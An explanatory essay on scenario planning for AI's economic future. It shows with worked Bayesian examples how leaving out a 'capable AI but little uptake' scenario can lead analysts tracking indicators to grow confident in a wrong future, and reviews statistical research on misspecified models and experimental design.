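# Incomplete scenario sets and misleading AI signposts

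## What scenario sets, indicators and the catch-all hypothesis are

Scenario planning means describing several ways the future could go instead of forecasting a single one. Governments, companies and research groups apply it to artificial intelligence because experts disagree about how fast the technology will improve and how it will affect jobs and output. Some of these organizations then follow the news and statistics to judge which scenario is unfolding. If the actual one is missing from their list, they can reach a wrong answer even with good evidence and careful analysis.

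Suppose a ministry works with two futures, one in which AI advances and transforms the economy and one in which AI stalls and changes little. Its analysts track AI systems' scores on capability tests, and the scores climb year after year. A stall would not produce such scores, so the analysts conclude that the first future is coming, and the ministry prepares for fast growth and a wave of office redundancies. The AI systems do keep improving, but firms hardly reorganise their work around them, and output and employment look much as they would have without AI.

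The analysts read the scores correctly, but their list tied capability to economic uptake, and the two can separate. Capability is what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them for it. Economic uptake is the extent to which AI use shows in output, productivity, wages or employment. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five futures from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), generally assumes that higher capability brings higher adoption. Its stated limitations include the possibility that high capability could coexist with low adoption if access stays restricted or if legal, organisational and cultural barriers hold firms back.

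### Scenarios, indicators and probabilities

A scenario is a description of a possible future, and a scenario set is the list of scenarios an analyst or panel chooses among. A couple planning an outdoor wedding might have a set of two, a dry afternoon and a wet one. An indicator, or signpost, is something observable, chosen in advance, whose value should show which scenario is coming true. The couple might choose the barometer reading on the morning of the wedding. Choosing it in advance makes it harder to reinterpret the reading later in favour of the afternoon they were hoping for.

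How far a reading should change anyone's mind depends on probabilities. The likelihood of an observation is its probability if a given scenario is true. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon gives the example of an X-ray in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*. If a certain appearance shows up on the film in 90 percent of patients who have a disease, the likelihood of that appearance, given the disease, is 90 percent. It is easy to confuse this likelihood with the probability that a patient whose film looks that way has the disease. That probability could be far lower, because it also depends on how rare the disease is and how often healthy people's films look the same. Everyday English uses "likelihood" for both. When GO-Science places the likelihood of each scenario outside the scope of its work, it means the probability of the scenario itself.

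Another of Salmon's examples shows how these parts work together. A factory has a new machine that makes 5,000 can openers a day and an old one that makes 1,000. One percent of the new machine's output is defective, and three percent of the old machine's. An inspector picks a can opener at random from the day's production, finds that it is defective, and wants to know which machine made it.

Before the inspector tests the can opener, the probability that it came from the new machine is 5/6, because that machine makes five sixths of the output. This is the prior, the probability of a hypothesis before anyone takes the observations into account. An opener from the old machine is three times as likely to be defective as one from the new machine. This factor of three is the likelihood ratio, the likelihood of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its likelihood under another. The posterior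 is the probability after the observation. The new machine makes about 50 defective openers a day and the old one about 30, so the probability that a defective one came from the new machine is 50 in 80, or 5/8. The defect is evidence for the old machine, but the opener is still more likely to have come from the new one, which makes five times as many openers.

When observations keep favouring the same hypothesis, their likelihood ratios multiply, and the prior matters less and less. Salmon gives the example of a coin that lands heads in 63 of 100 tosses. That result is about 25 times as probable from a coin weighted 60 to 40 towards heads as from a fair one. Someone who began by thinking a fair coin ten times as probable as the weighted one should now favour the weighted one by about five to two. If the same share of heads continues for 500 tosses, the ratio passes ten million to one, and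 the initial preference for the fair coin hardly matters. This confidence is only in one coin over the other, because the calculation leaves out other explanations, such as someone recording the results carelessly.

Scenarios are mutually exclusive if no two of them can be true together. A set of scenarios is exhaustive if it covers every possibility, so that one of them must be true. The options "car" and "train" on a form for commuters are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, because someone who drives to the station could tick either box and a cyclist has no box to tick. The two machines in the factory meet both conditions, and the figure of 5/8 depends on that. If a third machine had also been running, the inspector's answer could have been badly wrong even though every number used to calculate it was right.

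### Stress-testing a plan and monitoring which future arrives

People put scenario sets to two different uses, and the uses make different demands on the list.

The first is stress-testing. GO-Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual for civil servants, describes it as testing a policy or strategy against a set of scenarios, trends or events to see how well it holds up in each. The wedding couple does this when they ask whether the marquee would cope with heavy rain and also with a heatwave. The manual's main method for building scenarios is to pick two important and highly uncertain developments, draw them as crossing axes, and describe the four worlds in the corners. GO-Science warns that there are always more scenarios than an exercise can include, and calls choosing a few sufficiently different ones as much art as science.

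An incomplete set of scenarios is reasonable for stress-testing, because planners need the scenarios to be varied. If a retraining scheme for office workers fails in one of four scenarios, the planners have found a weakness in it. Leaving out a fifth scenario means they miss one test, but the other four results are still valid.

Monitoring is the attempt to find out which future is arriving. An analyst uses indicator readings to shift probability between scenarios, so whatever one scenario loses, the others gain. This assumes that one of the listed scenarios is true. Omitting a scenario therefore does more harm in monitoring than in a stress test, because the probability it deserved is shared among the listed scenarios, which distorts the assessment of them. Overlap between scenarios is a further problem, since evidence for one may also be evidence for another.

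Problems arise when someone uses a scenario set built for stress-testing to monitor events. This is easy to do, partly because the same documents encourage both uses. In its toolkit, GO-Science tells readers that no single scenario will come true, although parts of several probably will, and in the next sentence promises that working through the scenarios will help them recognise early warning signs. The 2026 AI set also includes early warning among its uses, although its drafters disclaim both exhaustiveness and mutual exclusivity.

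On a modest reading, that offer is sound. An official who has spent an afternoon thinking through a world of frequent AI-enabled cyberattacks will probably notice the first few attacks sooner, and doesn't need to believe the list of scenarios is complete. Tallying the signs to decide which of the five scenarios the country is in goes too far, because the answer can be correct only if one of the five is true.

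Statisticians argued over questions of this kind long before anyone wrote AI scenarios. In a discussion printed in 1962, and reposted in 2015 as *The “catch-all” factor*, George Barnard objected that nobody can list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data. Leonard Savage, a leading advocate of Bayesian methods (the approach that runs from priors to posteriors), agreed that this was a danger and gave an example. Anyone who asks "What is the melting point of californium?" is in effect assuming that a list of temperatures covers every possible answer, but the metal might pass straight from solid to vapour, or behave like glass. An experimenter can still calculate a probability for each temperature by assuming that a melting point exists, but the calculation then leaves out the chance that there is none.

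Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian, saw no great difficulty in this. Lindley said that all such probabilities are conditional on the hypotheses under discussion, and that if somebody has a new idea, it can be added to the list. The statistician Egon Pearson replied that people begin by knowing that their probabilities are conditional and "when you come to the answer you forget about it". Lindley was right about the logic, but Pearson's remark is more useful to anybody running a monitoring exercise. A caveat in the introduction to a scenario report can easily be left out of the briefing that a minister reads two years later, and "the most probable of our five scenarios" then becomes "the most probable future".

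### The catch-all hypothesis

The catch-all hypothesis is that none of the listed scenarios is true. Adding it makes any list exhaustive. In the ministry's case, it would have been a third entry, and it would have covered the world in which AI advances while the economy changes little, even if no one at the ministry had thought of that world.

Philosophers usually credit the idea to the physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony and the essay *Scientific inference* (1970). Ruhmkorff's *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, for example, cites the essay in defining the catch-all as the hypothesis that all available theories are false. The word is a little older. In the 1962 discussion, Savage had already proposed completing any list with "a catch-all 'something else'". Shimony made the idea part of a general account of open-minded reasoning. *Vindication*, where Shimony later restated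 the account's central principle, says that any seriously proposed hypothesis should start with enough probability to have a chance of being accepted when the investigation ends. Shimony treated hypotheses that nobody had yet proposed in a similar way. According to Salmon, Shimony reasoned that science has proved difficult and frustrating, so the explicit candidates deserve fairly low priors and the catch-all a fairly high one.

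Savage, by contrast, had thought that "something else" was usually very improbable. Lindley wrote its probability as ε, the letter mathematicians use for tiny quantities. Barnard remarked that "choice of letter has an emotional significance" and pointed out that ε might be anything up to one.

The history of optics gives some support to the higher figure. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists asked whether light was a wave or a stream of particles, but did not seriously consider how probable their observations would be if neither theory were correct. The Scottish physicist David Brewster found that sunlight that has passed through certain gases shows dark lines at precise places in its spectrum, which neither theory could explain. The wave theory still dominated because it explained most other evidence better than the particle theory did. Salmon writes that, with hindsight, the catch-all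 was looking very strong by then, since explaining the lines eventually took a new physics of the atom. This is only one episode, and it favours Shimony, but it shows that a theory can outperform its only listed rival for decades even though neither is correct.

The catch-all is an odd member of any list because it describes nothing in particular. It includes possibilities that people have considered and dropped, and others that no one has imagined. Barnard asked Savage for the probability that a penny lands heads given "something else", and answered that nobody knows. Analysts have the same difficulty with indicators. They can say roughly what test scores to expect if AI progress stalls, but they have no obvious score to expect if "none of the above" is true.

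The difficulty eases when somebody takes a specific possibility out of the catch-all and describes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives a medical example. A doctor weighing several diagnoses always has a catch-all, which is that the symptoms come from some other cause. When researchers discover a new disease, it becomes an explicit candidate and the catch-all shrinks. The doctor can now ask how often that disease produces these symptoms, which was impossible while it was an unnamed part of the catch-all.

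A list can also be exhaustive but too coarse to be useful. Ruhmkorff illustrates this with the study of human origins. Four options cover every possibility: humans evolved only in Africa, only elsewhere, both in Africa and elsewhere, or not at all. As genetic data accumulated, however, researchers began comparing different amounts of interbreeding between modern humans and archaic populations, and the four options were of little help with that. The ministry could create the same problem by renaming its two futures "AI transforms the economy" and "AI does not transform the economy". The list would be exhaustive, but its second entry would cover both a technical stall and a world full of capable AI that firms barely use, which lead to opposite expectations about the test scores the analysts are watching.

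## How indicators come to favour a wrong scenario when the true one is missing

Bayes' rule shows how the ministry could grow confident in the wrong future without making an arithmetic error. The analyst first gives each scenario on the list a prior, with the priors adding up to one. When observations arrive, the analyst multiplies each prior by the likelihood of those observations under that scenario. The products nearly always add up to less than one, so the analyst divides each by their total. This last step, normalisation, makes the posteriors add up to one.

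Normalisation also hides how poorly the scenarios fit the observations. If two scenarios have equal priors and the observations have a probability of 0.4 under one and 0.1 under the other, the posteriors are 80 and 20 percent. The posteriors are the same if the probabilities are 0.0004 and 0.0001, even though the observations were then very improbable under both scenarios.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, give the example of a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests them for salmonella. The inspector assumes that 1 percent of dishes are infected in a kitchen that takes the legal precautions, and 20 percent in a kitchen that does not. All five dishes test positive. That result is 3.2 million times as probable in the careless kitchen as in the careful one, so with even priors the inspector should be more than 99.9999 percent sure that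 the kitchen is careless. But even a careless kitchen would produce five infected dishes only about once in 3,000 visits. The inspector begins to suspect that the test strips are contaminated and would turn positive on anything. If this hypothesis had been included from the start with a prior of 1 percent, its probability would now be about 98 percent.

The inspector cannot reach that suspicion through Bayes' rule alone. A hypothesis missing from the list has a prior of zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. De Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, notes that on the standard account the probability stays at zero even if somebody formulates the hypothesis later. The theorems guaranteeing that the posteriors will almost surely converge on the truth apply only when the truth is on the list, and without it the posteriors can stay wrong for ever.

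### The ministry's two scenarios and the one it omitted

The ministry considers two scenarios. In A, capability and the economy both surge, and in B, neither does. It omits a third, C, in which capability surges but the economy does not.

The analysts follow two kinds of indicator. A capability indicator, such as a record score on a programming test, has a 0.8 probability of appearing under A or C and a 0.2 probability under B. An economic indicator, such as a jump in output per worker, has a 0.8 probability of appearing under A and a 0.2 probability under B or C. Suppose that two capability indicators appear and three economic indicators do not.

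| Scenario | Likelihood of the five results | Posterior with only A and B listed (priors 50/50) | Posterior with C listed (priors 45/45/10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: both surge | 0.8² × 0.2³ = 0.005 | 20% | 5% |
| B: neither surges | 0.2² × 0.8³ = 0.020 | 80% | 21% |
| C: capability only | 0.8² × 0.8³ = 0.328 | not listed | 74% |

With only A and B on the list, each capability indicator that appears multiplies the odds in favour of A by four, and each economic indicator that fails to appear multiplies the odds in favour of B by four. Three results favour B and two favour A, so the final odds are four to one in favour of B. The analysts report an 80 percent probability that AI progress has stalled, even though both of their capability indicators have just appeared.

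These results were 16 times as likely under C as under B, so C needs only a small prior to overtake B. A prior of 10 percent rises to 74 percent, and a prior of 5 percent rises to 57 percent. A prior of 1 percent reaches only 21 percent, but the ministry would still see from that rise that something was amiss.

More evidence makes the error worse. Suppose the analysts follow four capability indicators, all of which appear, and ten economic ones, none of which do. The odds in favour of B are four to the sixth power, or 4,096 to one, and its posterior is 99.98 percent. If they had followed ten capability indicators and four economic ones in the same world, with the same pattern of results, A would have 99.98 percent. A labour ministry that mostly follows employment statistics could therefore be practically certain of B, while an AI institute that mostly follows capability tests is practically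 certain of A. If their lists had included C with a prior probability of 10 percent, both would give it about 98 percent.

The result also depends on how analysts count the indicators. Multiplying likelihoods in this way assumes that the indicators are independent given the scenario. But ten economic series might all derive from the same national accounts, so that if one stays flat the rest will too, and they amount to a single observation. If the four capability tests really are independent, the tally then becomes four against one, and the posterior shifts from 99.98 percent for B to about 98 percent for A. Correcting the count is good practice, but here it only shifts the posterior from one wrong scenario to another.

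### Convergence on the closest wrong scenario

The example follows a general pattern. As independent evidence accumulates, the posterior concentrates on whichever listed scenario is closest to the truth, in a sense of "closest" that comes from information theory. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To calculate it, take each possible observation, find the logarithm of its true probability divided by its probability under the scenario, and average these logarithms, weighting each by the true probability:

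D = Σ p(x) × ln [ p(x) / q(x) ]

Here p(x) is the true probability of observation x and q(x) is its probability under the scenario. The divergence is zero when the scenario gives every observation its true probability, and positive otherwise. Roughly, it measures how quickly evidence builds up against the scenario relative to a perfect description of the world.

Suppose C is true, so an economic indicator has a probability of 0.2 of appearing. Under A, that probability is 0.8. A's divergence on the indicator is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2), or about 0.83, while B's is zero because B and C agree about the economy. On a capability indicator, A's divergence is zero and B's is about 0.83. B is therefore closer to C when economic indicators outnumber capability indicators, and A is closer when capability indicators outnumber economic ones.

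Berk (1966) established the classic result in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses even though none of them is correct. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, describes these as the hypotheses that best approximate the truth in the Kullback-Leibler sense. Berk also found that the set may contain more than one hypothesis, and that the probabilities within it may never converge.

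Berk's result was for repeated observations of the same kind, such as tosses of one coin. Monitoring combines different kinds of observations, such as programming tests and wage surveys, and some depend on earlier ones, as this year's wages depend on last year's. Later work covers many of these cases. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) offers a preliminary extension to independent observations of different kinds. Shalizi deals with observations that depend on each other in complicated ways, and again finds that hypotheses lose probability if their divergence from the truth grows faster than the minimum.

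*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies the setting nearest to the ministry's, in which a person repeatedly chooses an action, sees what happens, and updates beliefs within a model that leaves something out. For two models, the odds in favour of the one closer to the truth grow roughly as e raised to the number of observations times the difference in divergence. Which model is closer depends on how often the person has taken each action, because different actions produce different evidence. Choosing which indicator to look up is one such action. If two in every five of the ministry's indicators concern capability, A's average divergence is 0.50 and B's is 0.33. After 100 indicators, the typical odds in favour of B would be about 17 million to one.

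Esponda and colleagues also allow beliefs to influence later actions, which could easily happen at the ministry. Analysts who think AI is stalling may see little point in paying for more capability tests. Their next set of indicators would then focus even more on the economy, where B predicts well, and B would gain more support. In some models, the feedback instead keeps people's actions from ever settling, because each choice produces evidence that undermines it.

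Bayesian updating does not always converge on the closest hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted standard regression models with a constant noise level to data in which the noise level varied. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to worse and worse models with more and more terms. This matters mainly to statisticians who compare large families of models. With two or three fixed scenarios and plenty of independent indicators, the posterior does converge on the closest scenario in the long run.

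### Near-certainty between equally wrong models

Yang and Zhu (2018) show in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* that when the listed scenarios are all about equally far from the truth, their posteriors become very uneven in large datasets.

Their simplest case is a fair coin with two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40 percent of the time and that it lands heads 60 percent of the time. Both are equally wrong, and each starts with a prior of one half. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60 percent hypothesis by 1.5, and every tail divides them by 1.5. The posterior therefore depends only on the difference between the number of heads and tails, and a lead of 12 for either side puts the hypothesis that favours it above 99 percent. In a thousand tosses of a fair coin, a lead of 30 either way is not unusual.

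Moderate posteriors become rarer with more tosses. Both hypotheses have a posterior between 1 and 99 percent in 27 percent of datasets after 1,000 tosses, 9 percent after 10,000, and 0.9 percent after a million. In the rest, one of the two false hypotheses has a posterior above 99 percent. This happens equally often for each hypothesis, since nothing about the coin favours either.

The same thing can happen to the ministry. Suppose C is true and the analysts follow 50 capability indicators and 50 economic ones, which makes A and B equally wrong. There is about a 70 percent chance that either A or B will end up with a probability above 99 percent, and which one does depends on a few indicators that happened to give misleading results.

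If one hypothesis is slightly less wrong than the other, the data eventually favour it, but this can take a long time. Yang and Zhu compared a 42 percent hypothesis with a 60 percent one, again for a fair coin. The 42 percent hypothesis is nearer the truth, but after 1,000 tosses, 14.8 percent of datasets gave the 60 percent hypothesis a posterior above 99 percent. Such errors occur in more than 1 percent of datasets at every sample size from 36 to 11,611 tosses. Yang and Zhu write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". They found no such problem when both hypotheses are wrong in the same direction, as with 40 and 42 percent. It arises when the hypotheses lie on opposite sides of the truth, which is a concern for scenario sets because scenario writers tend to choose contrasting futures.

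Yang and Zhu were trying to explain why Bayesian methods in evolutionary biology often give family trees of species a probability of 100 percent, including trees that contradict each other. In one simulation they generated DNA sequences for four species from a known tree, then compared the three possible trees using a slightly wrong model of how DNA changes. The true tree was on the list this time, but with 10,000 DNA sites the method still gave a wrong tree a probability above 99 percent in 16.6 percent of the simulated datasets. With a million sites the errors disappeared. A geneticist may well be able to get more DNA, but a government department will never have a million independent signs of where AI is heading.

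Overrating the evidence makes extreme posteriors more common. Yang and Zhu show this with an unbiased balance and only two hypotheses, that it reads too high or that it reads too low. When the experimenter assumes the measurements are more precise than they are, the posteriors cluster near 0 and 100 percent. Likewise, if the ministry's analysts had rated their indicators at 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the same five results would have given B a probability of 95 percent instead of 80.

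Yang and Zhu describe one possible position, that Bayes' rule is fine and the user made an error by leaving out the true model. Adding the fair coin to the list does solve the coin problem. They reply that extreme sensitivity to the assumed model is still undesirable in a method, and that in the case of the trees, adding the missing option makes the answer depend heavily on the prior given to that option. Both the position and the reply seem right. The user did make an error, but everybody who writes scenarios is likely to make it.

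### When the closest wrong scenario is good enough

A wrong scenario can still lead to the right decision. Suppose C is true, the ministry believes B, and it has to decide whether to set up a fund next year for office workers who lose their jobs to AI. Employment holds steady in both B and C, so the ministry decides against the fund, as it would have if it had known about C.

The same belief would mislead the ministry about how much to spend on defending hospitals against AI-enabled cyberattacks, because that depends on capability, where B is wrong. It would also mislead the ministry about later years. Under B there is little capability for firms to take up, whereas under C there is a lot they aren't using, and the economy could change quickly if whatever is holding them back gives way. The closest wrong scenario is therefore good enough if it agrees with the truth about everything that affects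 the decision, for as long as the decision has to last. The Kullback-Leibler divergence doesn't measure this, because it averages over whatever indicators the analysts happen to follow, regardless of which ones matter to the decision.

Research on experimental design supports the idea that some errors are harmless. In *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026), Go, Qian and Yoon propose choosing experiments to inform a particular decision rather than to reveal as much as possible in general. They prove that their method ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect the decision. In tests on locating a source, managing an epidemic and controlling drug doses, they found many more near-optimal experiments than the usual approach suggests.

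The ministry can therefore decide about the fund without settling every question about AI. But it does need to know which questions matter, and an omitted scenario can change which ones do. Someone who has never thought of scenario C has no reason to ask why firms aren't using the AI systems they could already buy.

### Why analysts discard the indicator that would expose the omission

So far we have taken the ministry's indicators as given, but in practice someone chooses them, and the usual way of doing so makes the problem worse.

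Following an indicator takes time and money, so it makes sense to prefer indicators that will distinguish between the scenarios. Statisticians design experiments on the same principle. *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* (2008) describes a simple procedure for deciding between two models: fit both to the data so far, make the next observation where their predictions differ most, and repeat. The result should then be close to one prediction and count against the other. The paper notes in a parenthesis that the procedure assumes one of the two models is correct. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) likewise recommends choosing among biological models by designing the experiment so that their predictions "differ as much as possible".

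Suppose an analyst at the ministry proposes a new indicator, that employers use a capability soon after it becomes cheap. Under A this has a probability of 0.9, since fast uptake drives the boom. The probability is also 0.9 under B, where the economy stays flat because AI can do little that is new, but firms are quick to use the few capabilities that do arrive. Under C it is only 0.2.

The indicator has a 0.9 probability of appearing under both A and B, so the likelihood ratio between them is one whether or not it appears, and the posteriors don't change. A colleague points out that the indicator can't help them choose between the scenarios, and they drop it. Yet it is the only indicator on which C differs from both A and B. Had C been on the list, the indicator's failure to appear would have favoured C over each of the others by eight to one and raised C's probability from 74 to 96 percent.

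The indicator is useless for comparing A with B because it tests an assumption shared by every listed scenario, that firms take up whatever AI can do cheaply. An indicator of any shared assumption has a likelihood ratio of one, so a sensible analyst with a limited budget will remove it. The more carefully the ministry selects its indicators, the less likely it is to find out that a shared assumption is wrong.

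In experimental design, the standard measure of an observation's value is its expected information gain, the amount by which it should reduce uncertainty about the hypotheses, averaged over its possible results. The unit is the bit, which is the information gained by learning how a fair coin landed. The table gives the values for the ministry's indicators.

| Indicator | Only A and B listed | C listed at 10%, before any results | C listed, after the first five results |
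|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Economic | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits | 0.06 bits |
| Quick use by employers | 0 bits | 0.16 bits | 0.30 bits |

Adding scenario C to the list makes the indicator of quick use by employers valuable, even without new facts about employers. With only the original two scenarios, the indicator has no value. With C included at a small prior, it is worth a little over half as much as the others. After the five results in the original example, it becomes the most valuable of the three.

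The indicator would have had some use even with only A and B. It had a 90 percent chance of appearing under each, so its absence should have surprised the analysts whichever scenario they favoured. That surprise would have been evidence about absolute fit (how well a scenario predicts by itself), which likelihood ratios don't measure.

### Experiments chosen under a wrong model

The ministry is a made-up case, but statisticians have studied the same fault in real methods. In Bayesian experimental design, researchers use a model to choose the most informative observation, make it, update the model, and choose again. They use this method in fields such as drug discovery, clinical trials and psychology. They call a model misspecified when it doesn't allow for the truth, just as a scenario set can omit the true scenario.

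Misspecification does more harm here than in ordinary statistics because, as Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) explain in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, the model both selects the data and interprets them, so an error in it can spoil both. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023), a survey of the field, warns of occasional "catastrophic failure cases" in which a method keeps making similar observations and ends up with a poor dataset. The survey says this happens because Bayesian methods account for uncertainty within the model but not for uncertainty about whether the model is right. The ministry's analysts were unsure whether A or B was true, and all their indicators addressed that question.

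Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, tested when choosing the most informative measurements biases a learner's results. In their simulations, the truth was a curve with some random noise, and a learner chose where to take measurements to fit a model to it. Some learners used a model that could bend, while others could only fit a straight line. Choosing the most informative measurements biased the results of the learners who assumed a straight line, and the bias was greater the further a model was from the truth. The researchers found the same pattern in a more complicated simulation of an experiment on people's preferences.

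Indicators can come to favour a wrong scenario partly because a wrong model can produce confident predictions where there are no data. A straight line fitted to one part of a curve may match that part well but be far off elsewhere. A model of the right shape can compensate for unevenly collected data, because a relationship fitted in one part also holds in the others.

Sloman and colleagues also point out that in these linear models, the most informative next measurement doesn't depend on earlier results, however odd they are. The experimenter could therefore write out the whole sequence of measurements before starting. The ministry's choice of indicators is fixed in much the same way, because an indicator with a likelihood ratio of one between A and B will still have a ratio of one next year, whatever happens in the meantime.

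Choosing observations without any theory can work better than choosing them to test one. Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman, in *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, built a computer model in which simulated scientists run experiments and develop theories from the results. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method*, scientists who chose experiments to confirm a theory, to refute one or to settle a disagreement between two were worse at reaching useful theories than those who chose at random. The ministry's analysts were also trying to settle a disagreement. Simulated scientists may differ from real ones in ways that matter, so this is weak evidence for abandoning theory altogether. But it does show that focusing on disputes between existing theories can make useful theories harder to reach.

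### What the proposed remedies would do for the ministry

The simplest remedy is to enlarge the model. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) calls this the natural way to deal with misspecification. For the ministry, it means adding C, and the earlier calculations show how well that works. But someone has to think of C first, so researchers have looked for methods that offer some protection when nobody has.

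One approach is to trust the evidence less. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, treat choosing an experiment as a game against an opponent who can distort the model, within limits, to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. The experimenter's best strategy includes modifying Bayes' rule by raising each likelihood to a power between zero and one before multiplying it by the prior. The power is lower when there is less reason to trust the model. Sloman and colleagues similarly concluded that learners who assume noisier observations suffer less bias.

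Raising the likelihood ratios to a power below one would make the ministry's analysts less confident in B, but it wouldn't correct their error. With a power of one half, B's posterior after five results falls from 80 to 67 percent. After four capability and ten economic indicators, it falls from 99.98 to 98.5 percent. B is still ahead, and C still has no probability. The discarded indicator would also remain uninformative, because its ratio of one stays one at any power. An indicator that has no value under the model as written can't gain any when an opponent makes the model less favourable.

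Other proposals in this family address a narrower kind of mistake. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025), for example, deals with outliers and wrong assumptions about noise, but the ministry could handle both correctly and still be missing a scenario.

Overstall and McGree (2019), in *Bayesian decision-theoretic design of experiments under an alternative model*, suggest using one model to choose the experiment and another, simple enough to work with, to analyse the results. The model used to choose the experiment can be more realistic. When they allowed for a gap between the simple model and reality, the resulting experiments were a compromise between the usual choice and an even spread of observations over the whole range.

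The ministry could borrow this idea and choose its indicators with a long list of scenarios while reporting on a short one, but it would gain less than it might expect. Overstall and McGree judge an experiment by its value to the model that analyses the results. If that model contains only A and B, the indicator of quick use by employers changes nothing in it and still scores zero. The ministry has to use the longer list for updating as well as for choosing indicators.

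Tang and colleagues change the rule for choosing observations. They show mathematically that, when the model is wrong, its error depends partly on whether the observations are representative of the situations in which people will later use it. The error also depends on whether the observations shift the fitted model further in the direction in which it is already wrong or back the other way. Their method looks for observations that are informative and representative and that shift the model back.

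They tested their method on a curve that the learner wrongly took for a straight line, on finding the sources of a sound, and on deciding when to take blood samples after giving a drug. In all three, it had lower error than both the standard method and random choice. In the last two, it did so with the least representative observations of any method, which suggests that representativeness is only part of the answer. The ministry couldn't apply the technique directly, because it needs a numerical model and many measurements. But the ministry can still use the idea that an indicator can be worth following for reasons other than its power to separate the listed scenarios.

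One practical reason to keep such indicators is that somebody may think of C later. The food inspector supported a hypothesis with results from tests done before anyone had considered it. If an official at the ministry proposes C in the third year, the analysts can recalculate using their existing capability and economic indicators. They will also have three years of the most useful evidence if they have recorded how quickly employers took up each new capability. If they dropped that indicator at the start because it did not distinguish A from B, they will have to begin collecting it then.

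## How live futures get dropped when a scenario set is built

The imaginary ministry left out scenario C because nobody there thought of it. Real scenario teams usually consider far more futures than they publish, so they can also leave out a future they have considered.

Most teams build a scenario set by choosing the uncertainties that seem most important, deciding how far each could go by the target year, and combining the outcomes in every possible way. They then strike out the combinations that seem implausible and write up a few of the rest. This is a form of morphological analysis, which analysts can also use to check a finished set.

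The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 set, records each step. A team developed the scenarios in a hurry in 2023 to inform that November's AI Safety Summit. It chose five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. Each had two possible outcomes, giving 32 combinations. The team struck out 19 as implausible or incoherent, and experts then voted on the remaining 13 to help choose the final five.

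### Choosing the uncertainties

The 2023 team began with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into the five. Even with only two outcomes each, 27 uncertainties would produce about 134 million combinations, so some grouping was unavoidable. But grouping can leave out futures in which the grouped uncertainties move in different directions. At the high end of the "use" uncertainty, for example, AI is part of daily life and the public feels positive about it, while at the low end people use it less and feel negative about it. Neither end describes a country where people use AI constantly but resent it.

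The uncertainty about AI use also covered AI's effects on jobs. For the 2026 set, GO-Science made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty in response to reviewers, so that the spread of AI and its effect on employment could vary separately.

A team may also drop an uncertainty because it seems to follow from the others. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents scenarios ranging from a plateau in AI progress to a runaway takeoff. The team listed 25 factors and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no outcome. It dropped "quick AI uptake", which it defined as more than a billion people using AI every week. It classed uptake as "downstream" because it seemed to depend on what AI can do, who develops it, whether its safeguards work and how hard developers compete. The team dropped job losses for a similar reason.

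Removing a factor that is a consequence of others makes sense if the others determine it. But the causes of uptake on this list all concern AI and its developers, not the organisations that would use it. If a hospital can't change its procedures, or a bank's lawyers won't accept the liability, uptake may stay low whatever the developers do. With uptake gone from the nine factors, nothing in the later steps required the team to consider a future in which AI is very capable but firms hardly use it. The definition of uptake would have been little help anyway, since a billion people could ask AI for recipes every week without affecting output.

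*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes four scenarios that differ only in capability, with AI progress stalling, slowing, continuing or accelerating. This suited their question of how far AI might advance. The nine experts they interviewed all specialised in computer science or robotics. The paper discusses adoption mainly as something that could speed up or slow down AI development. For each of the two faster scenarios, it adds a single sentence saying that rapid progress could coincide with slower public adoption.

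In this set, "progress continues" covers both a world in which firms reorganise around capable AI and one in which few firms use it. That makes the set too coarse for economic indicators, because nobody can estimate the probability of a jump in output per worker under "progress continues" without assuming something about uptake. An analyst in a hurry may well make that assumption without noticing.

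### Setting the range of each uncertainty

The next step is to decide what counts as high and low. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) described its two-ended uncertainties as "unrealistically binary". It used them to reduce the number of combinations, then put detail back when it wrote the scenarios. In 2026 it used scales from 1 to 5, whose ends mark the limits of what it considered plausible for 2030. A capability score of 1 still means AI far more capable than that of 2026. An adoption score of 1 still means widespread use, though mainly for certain tasks and with tight limits on what AI may do by itself.

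A scale excludes any future beyond its ends before the team combines any scores. In February 2026, four months before the new set appeared, Hobbs and colleagues judged it plausible that AI in 2030 would be about as capable as in 2025, but the capability scale has no score for that outcome.

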